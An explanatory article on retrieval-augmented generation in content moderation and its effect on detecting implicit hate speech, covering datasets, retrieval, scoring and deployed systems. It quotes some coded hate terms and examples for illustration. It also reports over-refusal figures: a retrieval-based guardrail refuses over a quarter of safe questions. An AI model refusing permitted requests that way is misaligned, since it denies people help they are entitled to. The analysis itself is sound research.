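# Retrieval-augmented generation in content moderation and its effect on detecting implicit hate speech

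## What is implicit hate speech, and what is retrieval-augmented generation?

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts an online platform keeps, hides or removes. No platform has enough people to read every post, so software makes many of these decisions. That software now often includes a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict and write more. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a store of text for passages related to a post and adds them to the model's input before it generates a response. In moderation this store, called the retrieval library, can hold passages of the platform's policy, past posts with moderators' decisions on them, or facts about people, events and slang. The hope is that the added text helps most with hate speech that avoids openly hateful words.

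### Explicit and implicit hate

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at someone for belonging to one. Groups are typically protected on grounds such as race, religion, sex and disability. Explicit hate speech uses openly hostile language, such as slurs or threats. One of the paper's test sentences, "I hate immigrants", is a mild example.

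Implicit hate speech attacks its target indirectly, through stereotypes, irony, allusion or coded terms. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) give an example from tweets linked to American hate groups: "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". The tweet contains no slur and doesn't name the group it attacks. They read it as mocking Disney for supposedly hiring only non-citizens, by which the writer means non-white people. A reader who didn't know where the tweet came from could take it for a complaint about labour policy.

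Their dataset sorts implicit hate into six types.

| Type | What it covers | A mild instance | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Casting the majority as the real victims of racism | Complaining that "white lives" do not seem to matter | 1,538 |
| Incitement | Flaunting the unity or power of one's own group, or praising hate groups and their ideas | Talk of a "white brotherhood" | 1,269 |
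| Stereotyping | Tying a group to crime, terrorism or other bad traits, sometimes with false history | A rhetorical question about black people and killings in Chicago | 1,133 |
| Inferiority | Implying that one group is worth less than another | Remarking that the best places to live are mostly white, and that this is no accident | 863 |
| Irony | Attacking through sarcasm, humour or satire | The Disney tweet | 797 |
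| Threats | Threatening a group's safety, rights or opportunities | Demanding an end to all non-white immigration | 666 |

Another 80 tweets fit none of these categories. The category names can be misleading, since "incitement" here includes simply boasting about one's own group, and a "threat" doesn't have to involve violence.

Software also misses some types more often than others. When ElSherief and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT, a small language model from 2018, it labelled 36.3% of the incitement tweets and 29.6% of the white grievance tweets as harmless, but only 9.3% of the ironic ones. The low rate for irony may partly reflect how the team collected its examples, so it doesn't show that irony is easy to detect. The team had at first found few tweets of irony (134), inferiority or threat, so they used an earlier BERT classifier to pick out more candidates and added posts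 from two other datasets. A classifier tends to do well on examples that a similar classifier selected, and these three types have the lowest miss rates.

### What a post can leave out

Some posts can't be judged without outside information. The simplest case is a post that uses an unfamiliar term. ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed, and 15 of them relied on coded symbols, such as the hashtag #WPWW ("white pride world wide") or the triple parentheses that antisemites put around a name or pronoun. Looking up the term would be enough to judge many of these. It would probably help less with the 15 misses that involved irony, or the 19 where the insult came from how two clauses connect, as in "I like him and he's white".

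Implicit hate speech may also hint at its target instead of naming it. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) labelled 10,000 Persian tweets and marked whether each hateful tweet names the group it attacks or only hints at it. Annotators also highlighted the words that conveyed the hate. In implicit tweets, 43% of the highlighted passages contained a named person, place or organisation, compared with 13% in explicit tweets. Many of the names were those of politicians and historical figures, and a reader who does not recognise them may miss the attack.

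Judging a post can also require the conversation around it. Brook and Markov (2025) point out in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* that most public datasets consist of isolated posts. They cite an experiment in which Menini and colleagues had people relabel a set of tweets with the preceding conversation visible. The share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. A missing conversation can therefore make a harmless post look hateful, as well as hide a hateful one. Ordinary material often lacks context too. In *Digital Guardians* (2025), four experienced annotators re-examined 91 reader comments from German online newspapers and decided whether each gave enough context to judge it. Individually, they marked 18, 21, 42 and 45 comments as insufficient, which also shows how much people differ on what counts as enough.

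Finally, the rule itself may be missing. HateCheck labels its test sentence "Artists are parasites to our society" as non-hateful because its definition of protected groups doesn't include professions. ParsHate includes occupation among its seven categories of target, so it could label a similar sentence about a profession as hate. Neither label can be worked out from the sentence alone. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, conclude that a moderation model should be given the relevant policy text and answer "does this violate the hate speech policy?" instead of "is this hate speech?"

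### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so changing that knowledge normally takes more training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) pairs a language model with a separate memory that anyone can read and edit, Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. A retriever finds the passages closest to the input, and a generator writes an answer from the input and those passages.

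In their system the retriever also gives each passage a weight, and the generator's answers count in proportion to it. If x is the input, y a possible answer and z a retrieved passage, then for a one-word answer

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top few passages, usually five or ten. Suppose the retriever gives one passage a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the model puts the probability of "hateful" at 0.9 after reading the first and 0.3 after reading the second. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

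Lewis and colleagues mostly tested question answering, but one of their tasks was close to moderation. The system gave each claim a one-word label for whether Wikipedia supported it, refuted it, or didn't have enough information to decide. It got 72.5% right, compared with 64.0% for the same generator without retrieval. They also changed which version of Wikipedia the system searched, without retraining it. With the 2016 version, it named 70% of that year's world leaders correctly. With the 2018 version, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders but only 12% of the 2016 ones. Being able to update the system without retraining may be the method's most attractive property for a platform that periodically rewrites its hate speech policy.

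The usual arrangement today is simpler. The system adds the retrieved passages to the prompt, the text that the model receives, alongside the user's input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for AI-Generated Content* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls this query-based RAG. It works even with a commercial model whose parameters the user cannot change. A working moderation system has further stages, such as splitting the policy into passages and reordering the search results.

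### Two ways to search

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) made embeddings practical for searching whole sentences. Before that, the accurate way to compare two sentences was to feed both into BERT at once, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took nearly 50 million comparisons and about 65 hours. Sentence-BERT embeds each sentence once, which takes about five seconds for all 10,000, and comparing the embeddings takes a hundredth of a second.

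The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which measures how far two lists point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The formula multiplies the lists number by number, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the lists are very similar. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it gives 0, so they are unrelated. Real embeddings often have 768 numbers or more.

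Sentence-BERT is faster than BERT but less accurate on unfamiliar subjects. Reimers and Gurevych tested how well each model's scores matched human judgements of whether two arguments were alike, on topics the model had not trained on. The correlation was 0.51 for Sentence-BERT and 0.57 for BERT, which read both arguments together. This weakness matters for hate speech because new slang is unfamiliar to the model.

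BM25 is an older method that works on words. It scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight:

score = Σ IDF(q) · f(q) · (k + 1) / (f(q) + k · (1 − b + b · L))

f(q) is how often the word q occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. The constant k, usually between 1.2 and 2, limits how much repetition counts, and b, usually 0.75, sets how much length lowers a passage's score. IDF (inverse document frequency) gives rarer words more weight. In a library of 10,000 passages, a word found in ten of them has a weight of about 6.9, and a word found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7.

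BM25 can therefore find an exact codeword that was not in an embedding model's training data, provided the library contains it. It finds nothing when the post and the passage use different words for the same thing. In tests by Lewis and colleagues, BM25 scored slightly higher than embeddings (75.1% against 74.5%) on a claim-checking task that relied heavily on names of people and places, but much lower (about 32% against 44%) on a set of ordinary search questions.

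### Prompting and fine-tuning

Zero-shot prompting asks a model to classify a post with no examples in the prompt. Brook and Markov, for instance, asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash whether a tweet was hate speech and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of examples with their correct labels. The examples can be the same for every post, or the system can search a library of labelled examples for the ones most similar to the post being classified. Few-shot prompting that retrieves examples this way is a kind of RAG.

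Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's parameters. Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 24,783 tweets that other researchers had labelled. A fine-tuned model learns the patterns in its dataset, including where the annotators drew the line between hateful and merely rude. This is useful if the platform draws the line in the same place, but to move it later, someone has to label new posts and train the model again. A comparison between RAG and "no RAG" means little unless the reader knows whether the model without retrieval was zero-shot, few-shot or fine-tuned.

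### How researchers score a classifier

Take an invented test of 100 posts, 20 of them hateful.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (20) | 15 | 5 |
| Not hateful (80) | 10 | 70 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here and drops sharply if either is low.

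The same calculations for the harmless posts give a precision of 70/75, a recall of 70/80 and an F1 of 0.90. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, here 0.785. Because it gives both classes equal weight, a classifier that never flags anything would have a macro-F1 of only 0.44, even though it would get 80 of the 100 posts right.

Many classifiers give each post a score between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the cut-off above which a post counts as hateful. A lower cut-off catches more hate but also flags more harmless posts. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that scores posts at random gets roughly the proportion of posts that are hateful, which is 0.20 in this example. AUPRC can't be calculated for a model that replies only "yes" or "no" unless the researcher also records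 how probable each reply was.

None of these numbers separates implicit from explicit hate. Suppose five of the 20 hateful posts were explicit and the classifier caught them all. It then caught ten of the 15 implicit ones, a recall of 0.67 that the overall figure of 0.75 doesn't show. Brook and Markov warn that macro-F1 can obscure how a classifier does on particular classes.

### The two datasets behind most of the results

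Latent Hatred, which many papers call the Implicit Hate Corpus, is a dataset of tweets. ElSherief and colleagues chose the three most followed accounts in each of the main ideological clusters of American hate groups and collected 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017. They kept tweets with words typical of each ideology, then removed those that an existing classifier flagged as offensive or that contained a listed slur or swear word. Human annotators labelled the remaining tweets. The version that Brook and Markov use has 21,480 tweets, of which about 62% are not hateful, 33% are implicit hate and 5% are explicit hate.

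This history limits what the dataset can show. Even the harmless tweets come largely from hate groups and their followers, so they resemble the hateful ones more than an average user's posts would. The filter had also removed most of the slurs, so any comparison of gains on implicit and explicit hate within Latent Hatred is between a large implicit class and a small, atypical explicit one.

Papers also use different versions of ElSherief and colleagues' dataset. *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024) uses 19,112 tweets, while *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Lin, 2022) uses 12,143, nearly half of them implicit hate. ElSherief and colleagues report a total of 22,584 after their later additions. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

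HateCheck consists of 3,728 short test cases that Röttger and colleagues wrote themselves, mostly from templates with a slot for the group's name. They cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The cases are divided into 29 tests, each of which checks one ability. Eighteen tests contain hate (2,563 cases), and eleven contain harmless sentences that look like it (1,165 cases), such as a reply that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. The harmless cases help expose over-sensitivity, the tendency to call a post hateful because it mentions a group or contains a charged word. In 2020, Google's Perspective, a widely used commercial classifier, correctly classified only 3.8% of the negated sentences, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

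HateCheck is of little use for measuring how well a system detects implicit hate. Only one of its 29 tests, with 140 cases, is named implicit derogation, and Röttger and colleagues deliberately left out humour and anything that depends on context outside the sentence. HateCheck has also become easy. By spring 2025, Willats and colleagues had measured an F1 of 0.996 on it for the hate categories of OpenAI's moderation service without retrieval, which leaves almost no room for retrieval to improve the score.

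### How far people agree on the labels

All of these scores treat the human label as the truth. Researchers check that assumption with kappa, a measure of how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.93 on HateCheck, which is unsurprising because its sentences were written to be clear. It is much lower for real posts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives 0.46 for HateXplain, a well-known dataset of hateful posts.

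Annotators agree less on implicit hate than on hate in general. Bokaei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.69 for agreement on whether a Persian tweet is hateful, 0.51 for implicit hate, and 0.43 for hate that relies on a cultural or historical reference. In that last category, annotators often disagreed because only some of them recognised the reference. About 16% of the implicit tweets needed discussion to settle the label, compared with 6% of the explicit ones. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) adds that it can be hard to tell hostility towards a group from criticism of a policy, for example in a tweet against immigration.

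In Latent Hatred, three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither, and all three agreed on 45.6% of the tweets. Sorting implicit hate into types proved too subtle for crowdworkers, so ElSherief and colleagues trained three research assistants to do it. The assistants' agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.61 at first to 0.55 halfway through, and from 0.40 to 0.31 for irony. After those checks, each assistant labelled a separate share of the tweets alone, so most of the type labels come from one person's judgment.

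Some labels look plainly wrong. When the four annotators in *Digital Guardians* relabelled their 91 German comments, all four rejected the existing label for five of them, which suggests that 5% or 6% of the labels in the whole test set are wrong. An improvement of two or three points on such a dataset is smaller than that error rate.

But a label that looks wrong to an outsider may be correct. Latent Hatred labels a tweet about Israeli Jews moving to Berlin as stereotyping. Brook and Markov list the tweet as doubtful because it seems merely to pass on a news story. However, it carries the hashtag #swrm, which is at the top of ElSherief and colleagues' list of hashtags most typical of the neo-Nazi accounts in their data.

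## How does a moderation system retrieve text and use it to decide?

Some of the work happens before any post arrives: staff fill the retrieval library, and software prepares it for searching. The rest happens each time someone posts. The system turns the post into a query, searches the library, keeps a few passages, puts them into a prompt and converts the model's answer into an action. An invented post can show what each step does:

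> Three more suitcase families on our street. Better start learning the new anthem.

Suppose "suitcase families" is local slang for recent immigrants. The joke about the anthem then implies that they are taking over. The post contains no hostile word, and a model that doesn't know the slang could classify it as small talk about neighbours. The scores for this post are also invented.

### Building and indexing the library

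Staff first decide how much text to store as one entry. They can store a past post whole because it is short, but they need to split a policy manual. A single embedding of twenty pages would mix all their topics together, and the model would then have to read all twenty. Smaller pieces match more precisely and give the model less to read, but a cut in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. Buonocore and Parimbelli (2025), in *RAR*, cut their documents into pieces of 2,000 characters, or roughly 500 tokens (the units of text that a model reads, each about three-quarters of an English word).

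An entry in a retrieval library can hold more than text. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of past cases built at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese platform also known as RedNote. Each case includes the original post, a structured summary, an embedding, the moderators' decision, their reason, and a threshold for how similar a new post must be before the case counts as a match. The test posts concern hostility between men and women, which is often implicit. The system's macro-F1 rose from 0.640 with 1,000 cases in the library to 0.838 with 40,000.

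The mix of cases mattered nearly as much as the number. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, macro-F1 fell from 0.838 to 0.693. When three-quarters of the cases had a near-duplicate in the library, the score fell to 0.695. A platform that simply copied its moderation log into the library would probably have both problems, since most logged posts are harmless and people repost popular ones.

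This stage mainly requires staff time. Twenty senior moderators labelled the initial cases for CaseLaw, and a batch entered the library only if a second check confirmed more than 95% of the sampled labels. After a policy change, staff search the library by embedding and by keyword for cases that the new rule affects, and relabel them without changing the embeddings.

Software embeds each entry once and builds an index, a data structure used to find entries similar to the post without comparing the post with every entry. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study of posts on the social network Bluesky, uses FAISS software for this. To save time, software usually searches large indexes approximately, so it occasionally misses a close match.

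### Turning the post into a query

The simplest query is the text of the post itself. Lu and colleagues found that this worked poorly on their long posts, which mix text, images and video. On a balanced test of 2,000 posts, the system caught 64.6% of the violating ones when it searched with the raw content. Searching with a language model's summary raised that to 72.5%. The best result, 85.2%, came from a query that combined a short statement of the post's claim with six to eight suspicious fragments copied word for word.

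The suitcase post shows why the original wording matters. A summary such as "the user comments on new neighbours" would lose the slang, which is the best clue to the meaning.

Rewriting the query requires running another model on every post, and Lu and colleagues trained theirs on 100,000 annotated posts. General-purpose models performed nearly as well in a separate test. With GPT-6.1-sol, the system caught 92.8% of violating posts, compared with 94.9% with the specially trained model. But GPT-6.1-sol's output varied enough between runs to change the five nearest cases for 8% to 12% of posts. A user who appealed could therefore get a different decision on the same post, which would make it harder for the platform to justify its decisions.

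### Searching, reranking and choosing how many passages to keep

Many systems search twice, once with embeddings and once with BM25 or a similar word-based method, and then merge the lists. The two methods score passages on different scales, so a common way to merge the lists uses only the ranks. For each list that contains a passage, the system adds 1 / (60 + its rank in that list) to the passage's merged score. The slang note in the table is fourth by embedding and first by BM25, so its merged score is 1/64 + 1/61 = 0.0320.

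| Library entry | Embedding similarity | BM25 | Merged score | Reranker score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past post, not hateful: "One suitcase each, five of us, two weeks. Wish me luck." | 0.70 | 6.2 | 0.0323 | 0.06 |
| Slang note: "Suitcase families" is a mocking name for recent immigrants. | 0.63 | 11.3 | 0.0320 | 0.91 |
| Past post, hateful: "Soon we'll need a passport to visit our own park." | 0.66 | 1.1 | 0.0317 | 0.79 |
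| Past post, not hateful: "A family from Lisbon moved in next door and brought us cake." | 0.74 | 0 | 0.0164 | 0.22 |
| Policy: Posts may not suggest, even as a joke, that immigrants are taking over a place. | 0.58 | 0 | 0.0154 | 0.84 |
| Policy: Users may criticise immigration law, including visa numbers. | 0.49 | 0 | 0.0152 | 0.35 |

A holiday post ranks first in the merged list because it mentions a suitcase. The most relevant policy passage ranks next to last because it shares no words with the post being moderated and is only loosely similar in meaning.

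A reranker can correct this. This model reads the post and one passage together and scores the passage's relevance. It is slow, so the system uses it only on a shortlist. Here it moves the slang note, the rule against takeover claims and the passport joke into the top three places and puts the rule that allows criticism of immigration law fourth.

The system then keeps the top few passages. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, measured the effect of this number in a live system at Qiyuan Tech that checks chatbot traffic for unsafe content and retrieves short notes drawn from past cases. Accuracy was 65.8% with one note, 82.1% with ten and 79.2% with thirty. Going from ten notes to thirty lowered accuracy and raised the time per request from 0.58 to 0.81 seconds.

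The highest-ranked passages can all support the same decision. The Bluesky study avoids this by retrieving the ten closest posts for each label, as well as harmless ones. That rule would have included the post about the Lisbon family in the prompt, but it also makes the prompt longer with every label the platform adds.

### Assembling the prompt

With the top four passages, the prompt for the suitcase post might read:

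> Does the post break the hate speech policy? Answer "yes" or "no". The notes come from a search and may not apply.
>
> Policy: Posts may not suggest, even as a joke, that immigrants are taking over a place.
>
> Policy: Users may criticise immigration law, including visa numbers.
>
> Background: "Suitcase families" is a mocking name for recent immigrants.
>
> Past decision: "Soon we'll need a passport to visit our own park." This post is hateful because it hints that immigrants are taking over.
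>
> Post: "Three more suitcase families on our street. Better start learning the new anthem."

This example prompt has about 120 tokens, compared with about 50 without the retrieved passages. Real prompts are much longer. A prompt in Sun and Zhang's system has about 3,300 tokens, including ten retrieved notes and a full list of safety categories. Sun and Zhang used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to compare several ways of choosing the notes.

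| Notes in the prompt | Accuracy | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0.29 |
| Chosen at random | 57.0% | 0.29 |
| The same 50 notes every time | 63.1% | 0.41 |
| The same short summary every time | 69.4% | 0.30 |
| Ten retrieved for this request | 82.1% | 0.58 |

The 35-point gain over no notes is in naming the exact category, from a tree with up to 94 categories at its lowest level. Accuracy on the 16 top-level categories, one of which is "benign", is closer to measuring whether the system recognizes hateful posts, and it rose only from 79.8% to 89.8%. Random notes also raised accuracy by ten points, so part of the gain doesn't come from finding relevant text. Retrieval raised the share of harmless inputs that the system flagged from 6.4% to 7.1%, while the fixed summary lowered it to 5.2%.

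Retrieval also makes it harder to reuse earlier computation. If many prompts begin with the same text, the server can process that text once and store the result, a technique called prefix caching. With caching on, a request took 0.30 seconds with the fixed summary and 0.58 with retrieval. With caching off, the fixed summary was slower, at 4.90 seconds compared with 1.49 for retrieval. It therefore makes sense to put the unchanging instructions before the retrieved passages in the prompt.

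The language model often costs more than retrieval. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tested models, without retrieval, on posts about suicide. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.05 per 1,000 posts and took 0.56 seconds per post, while the larger Fable 5 cost $7.13 per 1,000. At the lower price, a platform with ten million posts a day would pay about $10,500 a day.

Platforms therefore try not to send everything to a large model. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that filters out unlikely candidates and duplicates, groups similar ads, has the model review one ad per group and copies its decision to the others. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash uses cheap models for obvious messages and a language model for nuanced ones. Implicit hate is a problem for any such filter, because a cheap model may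 approve the suitcase post before retrieval can help.

### From the model's answer to an action

The system can take the model's "yes" or "no" as the label, but the probability of each answer gives more information. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.62 and "no" 0.31, with the rest going to other words. The probability of a violation is then 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.31) = 0.67. If it was 0.30 for the same post without the retrieved passages, then retrieval has changed the decision at a threshold of 0.5, which is called a flip.

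Retrieved text can shift all of a model's scores, so a threshold that worked without retrieval may stop working. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that return probabilities instead of text. They gave each model the five most similar past posts and the decisions made on them. On 3,689 Bluesky posts, retrieval improved Laya's ranking, raising the chance that it scored a random unsafe post above a random safe one from 0.658 to 0.723. But its accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell from 62.2% to 50.5%. Jev improved on both measures, from 0.902 to 0.940 in ranking and from 84.4% to 87.4% in accuracy. A platform that adds retrieval should therefore reset its threshold using posts with known labels.

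A system often works better with two thresholds than with one. It might remove posts scoring above 0.90, publish those below 0.40 and send the rest to moderators. The suitcase post, at 0.67, would go to moderators. How much work this saves depends on how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. When Mazzoni and Failla kept only the Bluesky decisions in which Jev's reported confidence was at least 0.8, 72% of the posts remained, and 94.3% of those decisions were correct, compared with 86.7% overall. On a set of offensive tweets, the same rule kept 55%, and 85.5% of those decisions were correct. The rule did not help with Laya, because only 19% of the Bluesky posts passed and the decisions on them were slightly less accurate than the rest.

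If a moderator decides that the suitcase post is hateful, staff can add it to the library with the reason, and the next post about "suitcase families" will have a close match. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* describes a similar process for training data, in which Google sends ads that need a more nuanced decision to trained reviewers and uses the results to improve its models.

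### Letting the search decide

In the systems described so far, the model uses the retrieved text as evidence when it answers. The Contextual Policy Engine of Willats and colleagues retrieves policy passages, and Class-RAG, a 2024 system, retrieves labelled examples. A system can also skip the model and decide directly from the search results.

Buonocore and Parimbelli call their version retrieval augmented rejection. It protects a chatbot that already searches a knowledge base to answer questions. They add documents that describe harmful intentions to the knowledge base and flag each one. If a search on a user's question returns enough flagged documents, or ranks one near the top, the system refuses the question before it reaches the chatbot. To block a new kind of request, staff only need to add a document.

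They tested it on held-out questions from HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions and conversations.

| System | Unsafe questions blocked | Safe questions let through | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval augmented rejection | 88.8% | 73.0% | 0.788 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own refusals | 69.4% | 93.3% | 0.822 |
| Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model | 51.5% | 97.8% | 0.779 |
| Rejection first, then Claude | 90.8% | 71.9% | 0.790 |

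The method blocks the largest share of unsafe questions, but it also refuses more than a quarter of the safe ones, and its F1 is lower than Claude's. These results probably overstate how well it works, because Buonocore and Parimbelli chose the thresholds after looking at the test questions and wrote the tripwire documents for the same subtopics that the test covers. False alarms would make up a much larger share of blocked posts on a social platform. If one post in 100 were hateful and the method blocked hateful and harmless posts at the same rates as in the test, only about 3% of the blocked posts would be hateful.

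CaseLaw uses a vote instead. It retrieves the 16 nearest past cases, and each counts as a vote for its own label if the new post is similar enough to meet that case's threshold. A simple vote among the three past posts in the table would mislabel the suitcase post as harmless, because the two harmless posts about families and luggage would outvote the passport joke. The separate thresholds are meant to prevent this. Lu and colleagues set them higher for cases with implicit cues, so that only very close matches count. If all three thresholds were above 0.75, none of the past posts would count and the suitcase post would go to a moderator.

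Voting makes policy changes easy to apply. The team relabelled a fifth of its 50,000 posts to match a revised policy and updated the library. Average recall over the four risk levels fell only slightly, from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a fine-tuned model's fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. The fine-tuned model had presumably learned from the old labels, so the comparison mostly shows how much recall drops without retraining.

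### Retrieving after the label is set

*PEACE 2.0* (Damo, Petiot and colleagues, 2026), a public demonstration tool, uses a fine-tuned BERT classifier to label a message before retrieving any text, so retrieval has no influence on the decision. The tool then searches 32,792 documents from the United Nations, EU law and the EU's fundamental rights agency for relevant passages. A language model summarises these passages and writes an explanation of the label. It can also use the three closest passages to write a reply to a hateful message.

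Three annotators rated 100 explanations from 1 to 5, half written with retrieval. For implicit hate, retrieval raised the average score for informativeness from 2.72 to 4.64 and for persuasiveness from 3.86 to 4.72. For explicit hate, informativeness rose from 2.84 to 4.38 and persuasiveness from 3.52 to 4.68. None of the five rating criteria covered whether the label was right. If the classifier labeled the suitcase post harmless, the retrieved passages couldn't correct that error, and a persuasive explanation might make it harder for a moderator to notice.

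### What platforms use

In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, a short account published by Google, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that classifies ads using retrieved examples and added reasoning. They report that this lets Google enforce its rules against new patterns of violation in "O(1) days", meaning a small, fixed number of days. The abstract contains no figures for accuracy or the number of ads the system handles.

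Sun and Zhang's live system processes about 12 billion tokens a day and uses the setting with ten retrieved notes. Their accuracy figures come from a separate set of 1,500 labelled examples, so they don't measure performance on live traffic.

The clearest numbers from a live system come from TikTok, where a similarity search helps decide on videos and no language model reads the matches. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system handles new harmful trends. Staff or software pick a few example videos, and the system compares each new upload with them. Depending on the similarity, it flags the video for review, restricts it or escalates it. It can handle a new trend within one day, while retraining a classifier takes five on average, and it cuts the cost of handling trends by more than 80%. On three trends with 486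 videos in total, it found over 95% of the videos, while the existing classifier found less than 3%. The classifier had never seen these trends, so this mainly shows that retrieval reacts faster.

*Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (Yew, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a TikTok system that combines both approaches. It splits each stream into 20-second clips and runs a classifier alongside a search for similar past violations, with a small reranker checking the matches. The search catches 76% of violations at 80% precision and adds about 22% to what the classifier finds. In live experiments, the whole system reduced views of unwanted streams by 6% to 8%. Many of its targets are pirated films and sports broadcasts, which are much easier to match than an allusion.

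Other platforms give a model more context without searching a library. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou uses KuaiMod, which reads a video's title, speech and on-screen text together with its 20 most popular comments, according to *VLM as Policy* (2025). Comments may help when a post only hints at its meaning, since other users often spell it out. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that Meta is moving more of its human review work to language models, but that alone doesn't show that it uses retrieval.

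Most published work on retrieval and hate speech is still at the prototype stage. Lu and colleagues describe adding cases from live logs, but their results come from fixed test sets. *RAG-Safe* (Salinas-Medina and Liu, 2026) combines retrieval with a decision rule that favours catching harmful content over avoiding false alarms. Salinas-Medina and Liu tested this approach on a deliberately small dataset.

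## Does giving the model the relevant policy passages improve its decisions?

Policy text makes a moderation system easy to update, but it is much less clear whether it makes decisions more accurate. Adding rules or definitions to the prompt has helped some models and hurt others, and the main study of a system that retrieves policy passages includes no comparison without retrieval.

### From "is this hateful?" to "does this break the rule?"

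A model prompted only to decide whether a post is hateful has to use the definition of hate it learned in training. Including the rule in the prompt narrows the question to whether the post violates that rule. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task this way, as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy. The same post can then have different correct answers under different policies, as with HateCheck's sentence about artists.

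*Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* (Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this idea that didn't use retrieval. The method split a policy into yes-or-no questions, one for each theme, and combined the model's answers with a fixed rule. After a policy change, staff could edit a question instead of labelling a new dataset. At 95% precision, the method improved recall on two private datasets, one of hate speech and one of commercial spam.

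When a model judges content against a supplied policy passage, its decisions depend on how well that passage is written. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) draw on their experience running safety teams at OpenAI and Meta. They warn that if a policy doesn't list the protected groups, a model may overlook some, such as those defined by gender, or add unintended ones, such as hobbyists.

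A rule also doesn't contain facts about the post. In the invented example about "suitcase families", the model can learn what to look for from the rule against suggesting that immigrants are taking over, but not who the suitcase families are. Policy passages should therefore help most when a model understands the hint but is unsure whether the platform forbids it.

### Which clauses in a definition help

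The simplest test is to include the same definition of hate speech in a zero-shot prompt for every post. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform policies, official documents and chatbots. They split the definitions into 14 elements and recombined most of these into new definitions, keeping each element's wording the same. Three small models then classified 3,901 texts from each of three datasets: HateCheck, Learning from the Worst (deliberately difficult texts) and Measuring Hate Speech (real social media comments).

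They also tried the definition that each dataset's creators used, which is the closest thing in the study to a platform's own policy. The table gives macro-F1 with no definition and with the creators' definition.

| Model | HateCheck | Learning from the Worst | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.848 → 0.767 | 0.721 → 0.739 | 0.759 → 0.742 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.786 → 0.751 | 0.561 → 0.538 | 0.791 → 0.771 |
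| Flan-T5 XL | 0.722 → 0.760 | 0.610 → 0.624 | 0.742 → 0.748 |

Giving the models the dataset's own definition lowered the score in five of the nine comparisons. It always raised Flan-T5's score and always lowered Mistral's. The largest drop, for Llama-3 on HateCheck, may be partly an artefact, because Melis and colleagues suspect that HateCheck was in that model's training data, which would have inflated its score without a definition.

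Some of the recombined definitions did better. The best one raised Mistral's score from 0.786 to 0.817 on HateCheck and from 0.561 to 0.622 on the difficult texts. But the team tried 17 of them and chose the best using the same texts on which it scored them, so a platform that has to choose its wording in advance should expect a smaller gain.

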